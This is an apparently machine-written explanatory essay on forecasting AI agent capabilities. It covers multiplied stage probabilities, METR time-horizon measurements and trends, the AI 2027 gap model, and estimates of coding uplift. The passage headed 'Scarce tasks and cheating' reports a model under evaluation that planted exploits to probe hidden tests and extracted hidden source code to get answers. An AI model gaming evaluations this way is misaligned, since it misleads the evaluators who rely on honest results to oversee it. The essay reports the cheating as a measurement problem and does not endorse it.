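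In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman and five acquaintances also estimated the 24 steps of a revised list. Their overall chances of success ranged from 65% to 1 in 1,500. The group was small and heard one another's answers, but the results disprove the idea that a long list forces everyone to a tiny number. The most optimistic person must have given the steps about 98% each on average. Kaufman was the most pessimistic, in large part because he put 95% on current freezing methods failing to preserve everything that matters. He gave that figure largely because a neuroscientist had argued that the damage was irreparable. A reader who doubts that argument can change that one estimate. Without that step, Kaufman's overall estimate would have been about 1 in 75.

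Kaufman also pointed out that businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will become customers, by estimating the share who get past each step and multiplying. He said this works fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can measure its conditional probabilities, for example by counting how many of the visitors who reach the payment page go on to pay. Forecasters have no comparable data for measuring the probability that AI agents will be cheap if they have good memory.

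### Which justifications hold

AronT, in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), agreed with Yudkowsky that multiplying stages tends to give answers that are too low, but disagreed with the usual explanation that forecasters skip other routes to the outcome. AronT argued that skipped routes matter in theory but usually add little, because a sensible list of stages covers most of the ways the outcome can happen. In AronT's view, the main fault is that people underestimate how strongly success at one stage should raise their estimates for the next.

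AronT gave two reasons for this. The first is that one general belief can affect several estimates. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps, for example, will think it more likely both that AI is hard to control and that it could seize power. The second is that forecasters usually examine an outcome because somebody else expects it. If the early stages happen, the other person probably understands something the doubter has missed. AronT compared this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without new information about the company. Similarly, if a forecaster doubts that AI agents will soon work alone, and memory arrives years before she expected, she should give more weight to the optimists' view of error recovery,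 even if she still doesn't understand why they hold it.

This is a good argument about what forecasters should do, but AronT had little evidence about what they actually do. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave high probabilities to one premise tended to give high probabilities to others. AronT warned readers to put almost no trust in this pattern. It also shows only that some reviewers were more worried than others, which could be true even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly. AronT had also heard people say that the method has a record of producing low numbers, but had not seen good evidence for it.

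One commenter on the post suggested that a skilled forecaster might have a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six stages, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest, which leaves only an 8% chance of underestimating none of them. This argument relies on the same multiplication of stages that it criticizes. The commenter also overlooks that a forecaster who is too low on one stage and too high on another may still reach an accurate final probability.

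### The reverse error

Listing alternative routes to a goal can inflate a probability estimate, just as listing requirements can shrink one. Suppose six independent routes could each reach the goal, and a forecaster should give each a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 26%. If the forecaster gives each route 10% instead, the total rises to 47%. At 50% each it is 63 in 64, as Soares noted, and even a hundred independent routes at 1% each give a total of 63%.

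An AI agent might get good memory from longer context windows, from notes that the harness keeps, from a searchable database, or from continued training. All four would fail together if models could not tell a sound conclusion from a mistaken one, because the agent would then store its errors in whichever memory it had. A forecaster who gives each approach a 30% chance and treats them as independent will conclude that good memory has a 76% chance, but because of this shared requirement the true figure could be close to 30%.

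A forecaster can often choose whether to list the requirements for an outcome or the requirements for it not to happen. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. He named five things that could prevent it and gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming the others had failed. Catastrophe required all five to fail. Lowering each of these probabilities by ten percentage points would raise the risk to 7.2%.

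Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the blogger had made all three of Yudkowsky's errors, even though the blogger had said he was using conditional probabilities. To show how little a modest-looking number can mean, Harms used the same method to make catastrophe look likely instead of remote. If humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and 99% feels like a reasonable guess for any one year, the chance of surviving them all is 37%.

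Soares had given a similar example in which humanity's survival requires enough time (50%), an easy enough technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), for a 22.5% chance overall. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since a less competent community might still solve an easy problem. He thought that some claims do have many independent parts and others don't, and that the skill lies in finding a list that matches the claim.

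### Repairing a list of stages

Two of the faults are errors of arithmetic, which can be shown without psychological evidence. A forecaster who multiplies unconditional probabilities for connected events gets the wrong joint probability. One who reports the probability of a single route as the probability of the outcome leaves out the other ways it could happen, and can fix this by adding an entry for each of them. To fix the first error, Carlsmith suggested making whatever connects the stages a separate premise. In Trump's case, the forecaster would estimate how likely he is to be a very effective campaigner, work out his chances if he is and if he isn't, weight each by its probability, and add the results. The invented example of the two kinds of candidate uses this method.

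The remaining objections concern how people think. Experiments give some support to the claim that forecasters adjust later estimates too little when they imagine earlier stages succeeding. Yudkowsky and Soares gave examples rather than data for the claims that forecasters avoid high probabilities and that sceptics pad their lists of stages. A forecaster can still guard against all three errors. To guard against the first, she can describe the earlier successes in detail, which makes them harder to ignore than a bare assumption, though she is still only imagining them. For example, before estimating the cost of the bookkeeping agent, she can write a page about a 2028 in which good memory and error recovery already exist, including how they came about and how much money they attracted.

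A forecaster can test whether her probabilities are too low by splitting a stage. If she gives error recovery 75% and then divides it into noticing mistakes and repairing them, the two parts should get about 87% each. If she gives each part 75% instead, the combined probability of error recovery falls to 56% only because she split the stage. If she has made enough past forecasts, she can also check whether the things she called 80% likely happened more often than that.

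A forecaster can guard against a padded list of stages by asking someone who expects the agent to arrive soon to write a competing list. She can then estimate the chance that the agent won't arrive as carefully as the chance that it will. If the two don't add up to 100%, at least one list is wrong. Raising every product by a standard amount would work less well than these checks, because it would make a forecaster who had already conditioned properly overestimate.

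## The case for forecasting the whole capability from its own trend

Instead of listing stages, a forecaster can give agents whole tasks, record how many they finish, and extrapolate the trend. An agent that does a programmer's day of work has to remember what it has already tried, use its tools correctly and repair its own mistakes. If it is bad at any one of these, it will usually fail. Its success rate therefore reflects every enabler the task requires, including how they depend on one another, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate how likely good error recovery is given good memory.

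Measuring the whole capability also captures the trade-offs and bypasses that make it hard to list the required advances. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a job. It has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. If the chance of a fatal mistake falls to 0.5%, the length it has an even chance of finishing doubles to 138 steps. The model might be making half as many mistakes or catching half of them, or a better harness might be catching half. The length doubles in every case, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict the cause.

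METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave a similar reason for measuring whole tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in the research paper of the same title, credited most of the progress to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. A single measure of task length reflects the combined effect of these improvements, but it doesn't show which abilities improved.

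### How METR measures a time horizon

That number is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method, which starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a program to sort things into categories. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

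METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

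Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR records every run as a success or a failure. A logistic regression finds the S-shaped curve that best fits those results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and p is the agent's probability of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means p falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

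For an invented agent with a β of 0.6 (using natural logarithms on the left) and a horizon of two hours, the curve gives a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour one. The curve is only a summary. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, a 2026 paper that applied the same method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic form as a convenience and does not claim that agents' reasoning really breaks down in this way.

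A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, though people often read the horizon as an even chance on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

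METR also doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, much of the bookkeeping agent's work in a month is short tasks repeated. The long part is the work that connects them, such as noticing that this week's invoice contradicts a discount the supplier agreed to three weeks ago.

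### The doubling time since 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models in March 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. With the new estimates, the pace of doubling depended heavily on the trend line's start date.

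| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last row comes from a new round of tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which METR published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is consistent with the reported pace. The horizon rose from 50 minutes to 40 hours in the 20 months between the two reports, which is about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. At the original doubling time of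 seven months, it would have reached only about six hours.

Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 4.2 times the current 40 hours, so reaching it takes 2.1 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents will have a 50% chance of completing month-long software tasks in about seven and a half months, around July 2027. If each takes seven months, they will reach that point in early 2028.

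The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the starting level, so errors in that level change it little. If the true horizon today is 20 hours instead of 40, the date comes one doubling later, or 3.6 months. A tenfold error would shift the date by about a year.

### Scarce tasks and cheating

The starting level is very uncertain because long tasks are scarce. The January 2026 collection had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that the best models had nearly exhausted the benchmark. By May, METR was warning that measurements above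 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

The choice of curve and tasks adds to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, makes little difference for most models but cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%.

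Cheating is a different problem. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. According to METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the model put exploits into trial submissions to learn about one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs.

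Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the work honestly. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, this choice affects the slope of the trend as well as its level.

### Why the slope is steadier than the level

Most errors in the level of the time horizon don't change its doubling time. If METR's testers all took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the trend line on a log scale would move up without getting steeper.

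ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast for month-long tasks by a little over four months.

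An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. If METR did, a typical expert would need more time on the long tasks than it recorded, and the true horizon would have risen faster than the measured one.

The doubling time is less steady when the tasks change. For models since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's first collection of tasks and 131 with the second, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the second collection is not an independent replication of the first, because they share 155 tasks. Doubling times from two entirely separate collections might differ by more.

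A more radical criticism is that the straight line is close to a tautology. shash42 (2025) argued in *How to game the METR plot* that, under the logistic formula, almost any model that solves one more task will appear to continue the trend. METR also tends to add models it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to improve at this kind of task.

The first part of this goes too far. The formula turns a better score into a longer horizon, but it doesn't affect when the better score arrives. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in the fit, so the regular timing is a real finding. The point about developers is harder to dismiss. If the trend partly records how much effort companies put into programming, anyone who extends it assumes companies will keep increasing that effort.

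Several trends can also fit the past well and give different forecasts. METR chose exponential growth because it fitted the AI models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date. But Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the January 2026 data and found that they matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. This disagreement matters less for a forecast seven months ahead than for one five years ahead.

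### Whether a tenfold rise always means the same thing

Even if the line continues, a forecaster needs to know what the hours on its scale mean. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption and used data from 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time.

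They found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from about two minutes to 30, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the apparent leap in the years after GPT-4 fell within the two-to-30-minute range.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports METR's chart. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well, even if its units of human time are doubtful.

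A forecast of when AI will be able to do month-long tasks depends on how difficulty increases with task length. The tasks in the data run up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones must follow the same pattern. If each doubling in length beyond 40 hours is twice as hard as the earlier ones, and ability keeps improving at its present rate, AI will be able to do month-long tasks in early 2028 instead of mid-2027. If there is another stretch where doublings are easy, it will happen sooner.

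Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks this problem affects every measure of AI capability, because none has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If he is right, "exponential" partly describes the scale. A forecaster can still use the trend to predict when AI will reach a particular level on that scale, if she has some evidence of what agents at that level can do.

### Work that is hard to check

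*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR's November tests, which included tasks where success depends on judgment. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that the staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Yet the same models can finish a week of programming. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

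The likely reason is that companies train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works well when a computer can check thousands of attempts at once, as in mathematics and programming, but poorly when nobody can define success exactly or when the answer takes months to arrive, as in choosing a research direction.

Other measurements show the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Epoch also tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that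 lead its index of general capability.

How much this delays a forecast depends on whether the gap between tests and real work stays constant. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons projected for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the tests by about 18 months at the present pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

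Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He inferred the test horizons from Epoch's index instead of using METR's direct measurements, four months is a short period, and critics objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. METR had found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels. This suggests that the growth rate carries over between fields better than the level does. It is weaker evidence about office work, where METR says a program often cannot judge whether a task succeeded.

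### Enablers the tasks never test

A trend in whole tasks reflects only the enablers that those tasks require. METR limits how much text an agent can produce in each run, but the time horizon it measures doesn't depend on whether the agent is cheaper than a person. An agent could therefore reach a one-month horizon and still cost more than the clerk.

Long-term memory may also go untested, despite the name "time horizon". An agent that works five times as fast as a person finishes a task that would take the person 167 hours in about a day and a half. It has to keep track of a great deal during that time, but it never has to recall what a supplier agreed to two months earlier. Self-contained tasks also don't test whether it can persuade a reluctant supplier to send an overdue delivery.

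For the bookkeeping agent, the trend therefore gives only one factor of a larger calculation:

P(agent by a date) = P(horizon is long enough by then) × P(untested enablers are in place, given that it is)

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the horizon will be long enough by the end of 2028. If she gives the untested enablers, memory and price, a 50% chance of also being good enough when the horizon is, the agent has a 40% chance of arriving by then. If she reports 80% because the horizon trend is regular, she is assuming that memory and price are certain to be good enough. Progress on the horizon should raise her estimate for them only if whatever lengthens the horizon also improves them.

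She could avoid the second factor by finding a measure closer to the job. The year-long simulated shop that Shi and colleagues built tests an agent's long-term memory and its ability to handle the consequences of its earlier decisions. But benchmarks like this are new, and they won't produce a trend that anyone can extend until several generations of agents have been tested on them.

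## The case for estimating the time each remaining gap will take

A 50% chance that memory and price will be good enough by the end of 2028 leaves out how late they might be. The other 50% covers both a memory that arrives in January 2029 and one that is ten years away. The forecaster could keep both items on her list and instead estimate how many months memory will take once agents can do month-long tasks, and how many more months price will take after that. If agents can do month-long tasks in July 2027, and memory then takes eight months and price another six, the bookkeeping agent arrives in September 2028.

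A gap model starts from a measured milestone and adds up the time needed to close each remaining gap. A longer list of gaps pushes the forecast date back, but it doesn't drive the probability towards zero as it does when the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the separate advances. If she gives a range of times for each gap, she also gets a probability for every possible date instead of for a single deadline.

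### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) contains the best-known gap model. It was part of the research behind AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates.

The forecast was for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". An AI company has one when 5% of its computing power can run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would be able to run 3,000 such agents. The agents must be able to carry out experiments in any of the researchers' fields, but they don't have to choose which experiments to run.

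The starting milestone was a high score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks such as making code run faster. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI system at the time scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set the milestone at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve on average. Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI would reach it between September 2025 and the end of 2030. Jurkovic's range ended in November 2026.

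An agent that reaches this score still isn't a superhuman coder, because the tasks are short, involve only a few hundred lines of code, and come with a program that scores each attempt. The forecasters therefore listed seven remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress. The table gives their median estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
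|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: month-long coding projects at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops: vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects: several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization: the AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed: 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
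| Other gaps, not yet known | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

### From months of progress to a date

The model simulates the time-horizon gap from a doubling time. The other six gaps follow log-normal distributions, so the logarithm of each gap's size follows a bell curve. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the 80% interval. Lifland's interval for feedback loops ran from 0.8 to 45 months, so his median was √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months. His average was about 21 months, because a log-normal distribution has a long tail of very slow outcomes.

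The model also draws the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7, on the assumption that if one gap is hard to close, the others probably will be too. If one gap falls in the longest tenth of its distribution, a second has nearly a 50% chance of doing the same, compared with 10% if the two were independent. The correlation makes both very early and very late dates more likely than independent draws would.

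The model adds up the gaps and converts the total into calendar time, on the assumption that AI speeds up AI research more and more as the gaps close. In Lifland's median estimate, algorithms are improving 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help by the time the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of progress in the model and computing power for the other half, so overall progress is nearly five times as fast. From 2029, the model halves the growth of computing power and of the human workforce. It also subtracts about a month because companies have better AI systems in-house than the ones they have released.

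Lifland and Jurkovic also built a simpler model that extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. These are the median dates from both models, along with each forecaster's overall judgment.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | August 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
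| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The ranges were very wide. Lifland's 80% interval from the gap model ran from 2025 to after 2050.

The simpler model also had to allow for the gaps. Lifland thought that a horizon of six months would be enough if METR's tasks were like real work and its human testers were as good as a company's best engineers. Since they weren't, he raised the requirement to ten years. That adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at his starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling. This is almost the same as the gap model's allowance of about 18 months for the five gaps other than time horizon and cost. He put more weight on the gap model because it lists the gaps explicitly instead of including them in a single threshold.

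Lifland's two dates differ partly because of the shape of the horizon trend. Going from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon in March 2025, to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take 73 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which would reduce the total to 37 months. In the gap model, the assumption about doubling times affects only the first gap.

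### Where the forecasters disagreed

Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for time horizon and cost than for the other gaps. The medians for time horizon and cost add up to 25 months for Lifland, 22 for Jurkovic and 26 for FutureSearch. The medians for the other five gaps add up to 18, 11 and 48 months. FutureSearch's later date therefore came almost entirely from those five gaps, where nobody had a trend to extend. FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three on time horizon.

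Dan Schwarz, who explained FutureSearch's reasoning in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, called feedback loops the biggest point of disagreement. Companies train models on work that people or programs can score. If a software project takes a person six months, people may need about that long to produce an example of it or check an AI's attempt, so he found it hard to imagine developers building an AI for such work in much less time. This is a good argument for a gap of at least six months, but not for one of 18 months, since a company can prepare many examples at once.

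Schwarz expected the price of a given amount of AI output to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic had started from an estimate of fiftyfold. A 30-fold reduction takes about 18 months at the slower rate and ten at the faster one. FutureSearch also thought that editing a very large codebase was a different kind of problem from editing a small one, and might require new training data. Its main candidate for an unknown gap was communication between agents, which have to divide up a project and combine the results.

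Lifland accepted part of the point about feedback. He wrote that progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but had then affected the real world less than he expected. In METR's November 2026 tests, the models failed to design useful AI evaluations, which suggests that FutureSearch was right to worry about this gap. But designing an evaluation is closer to choosing an experiment than to coding one, and under the definition of a superhuman coder, people still make that choice.

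### Gaps that close one after another or at the same time

Adding up gaps sounds like a claim that AI companies work on one problem at a time. The sum doesn't require that, because each milestone on the list includes all the earlier ones. An agent that passes the feedback milestone can also handle month-long projects and huge codebases. The time from the first milestone to the last must equal the sum of the intervals between them, whatever the companies do in the meantime:

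T(last) = T(first) + time from first to second + time from second to third + …

Like the chain rule, this is true by definition and depends on inputs that are hard to estimate. Each gap must be the time still left when agents reach the previous milestone. A forecaster who instead enters the time each problem would take from scratch will get a date that is too late, unless work on each problem can't begin until the previous one is solved.

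Suppose developing good memory will take 12 months from today and lowering the cost will take 10. If companies work on both at once, both will be ready after 12 months, with no gap in cost remaining once the memory is ready. Adding the two times would put the date 10 months too late. If nobody can start cutting the cost until the memory exists, the total of 22 months is correct. If developers can do half the work on cost in advance, the total is 17 months.

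Cost is the gap most likely to come last, because nobody can make a superhuman coder cheaper before one exists. But Jurkovic thought developers might never let running costs rise far above human wages, in which case the first superhuman coder could be cheap from the start.

Feedback loops overlap much more with the earlier gaps. Lifland first estimated how long the whole problem would take, and the midpoints of his ranges give about 19 months. He then reasoned that an agent able to complete massive coding projects would already have closed 50% to 90% of the gap, which leaves about four months. This discount for overlap was a guess, and it removed more than three quarters of the first estimate. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine his ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, which gave a median of six.

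Schwarz noted that the gaps might close in sequence or in parallel. If the medians in the table were full working times, and companies started on all seven gaps at once, the total time would be that of the longest gap, which is 18 months for Lifland, 16 for Jurkovic and 18 for FutureSearch, instead of 42.5, 32.6 and 74.6. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because the longest of several uncertain gaps tends to exceed the largest median. This would affect FutureSearch most, since it had five gaps of 11 months or more. But most of the 32-month difference between FutureSearch and Lifland would disappear, so how the gaps overlap can matter as much as their sizes.

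A log-normal gap is never zero, so the model can't represent a milestone that agents have already passed when they reach the one before it. Every gap added to the list therefore makes the forecast later. If a forecaster gives feedback loops six months, then splits that gap into "no tests" and "vague instructions" and gives each five, the forecast moves back four months even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. Padding the list can distort a gap model just as it can distort a product of probabilities.

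### Criticism of the model's structure

The most detailed critic was a computational physicist who went through the model's code. Much of his attack was on the faster-than-exponential horizon trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. Another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the time-horizon model still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

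The physicist also found that the simulation didn't use the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. It used the forecasters' own dates for reaching a score of 1.5. He thought this whole stage added nothing, because METR's horizon data already gave the model a starting point. With the stage included, Lifland's medians imply that the horizon would double about every six months until agents reached the RE-Bench milestone and every three months afterwards, although passing a benchmark doesn't make progress twice as fast.

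He saw no good way to validate estimates for the remaining gaps, because they were guesses about a technology that doesn't exist. He thought that a model with so many estimated inputs and so little data could give almost any date. By his calculation, Lifland's median from the gap model would have been four years later without the assumption that AI speeds up research, and that assumption also had little evidence behind it.

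Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. They paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that the RE-Bench stage was partly left over from a version that predated METR's horizon data. They defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, and said that leaving out an important factor because nobody has measured it would be worse than estimating it. They also called theirs the least bad model available and asked what people should use instead. That is a fair question, but even the best available model can deserve little confidence. The criticism of the speed-up turned out to be justified.

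In May 2025 Lifland revised both models after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gap model. The largest change was to account for diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement in AI software takes more research than the last. None of the changes he listed altered his estimates for the individual gaps after the first.

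### New gaps behind the old ones

Another objection applies to any list of gaps, even if the arithmetic is good. People are poor at working out which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps when AI closes the known ones. One reader of AI 2027 argued that such lists had been unreliable in the past for this reason, and pointed out that AI 2027's list left out the ability to come up with new ideas.

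Lifland answered that a coder doesn't much need that ability. He also thought it had usually been clear that earlier benchmarks were nowhere near the real goal, whereas a model that passed all these milestones would by definition be close to a superhuman coder. But he agreed that the history was a warning. People had once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

The entry for unknown gaps was meant to cover this risk. It made up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Nobody can derive the right share, but a record of earlier lists would help by showing how much of the delay came from problems the forecasters hadn't named.

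Kokotajlo later mentioned two plausible limits that had no entry of their own: continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, and data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He wasn't sure that either was necessary for automating AI research, so a list could be wrong to include them as well as to omit them. A company might make up for a lack of continual learning with huge files of notes and frequent retraining, and for poor data efficiency by pooling what thousands of agents learn.

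### A new model without the list

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both earlier models with its *AI Futures Model*. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can take over all of a company's coding work. This is similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat easier to reach. The new model has no list of gaps. It extends METR's horizon trend to a threshold the forecaster chooses, and simulates in more detail how computing power, human researchers and AI's own help drive progress.

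The project changed models mainly to better account for AI's effect on research. With every input at its median, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller expected speed-up before coding is fully automated, partly because the project had found a bug in the old calculation. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, including the computing power needed for experiments added another, and changes to other inputs, mostly about the horizon trend, added the rest.

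Without the list, forecasters again had to account for the gaps when setting the threshold, as in the simpler model of April 2025. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that in the spring he lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

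### Coding uplift and revenue

By August, the forecasters had decided the threshold was too uncertain to rely on alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that an automated coder might not correspond to any finite horizon, and that people disagreed strongly about the trend's shape. They added two other ways to estimate when the milestone would arrive.

The one they preferred was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extended the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level for an automated coder at 20:

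5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. This measure is appealing because it includes the gaps, so nobody has to guess how many months each one will take. If agents write good code but can't handle vague instructions or a huge codebase, engineers gain little from them, and uplift stays low.

Uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's own staff put it at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, while 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

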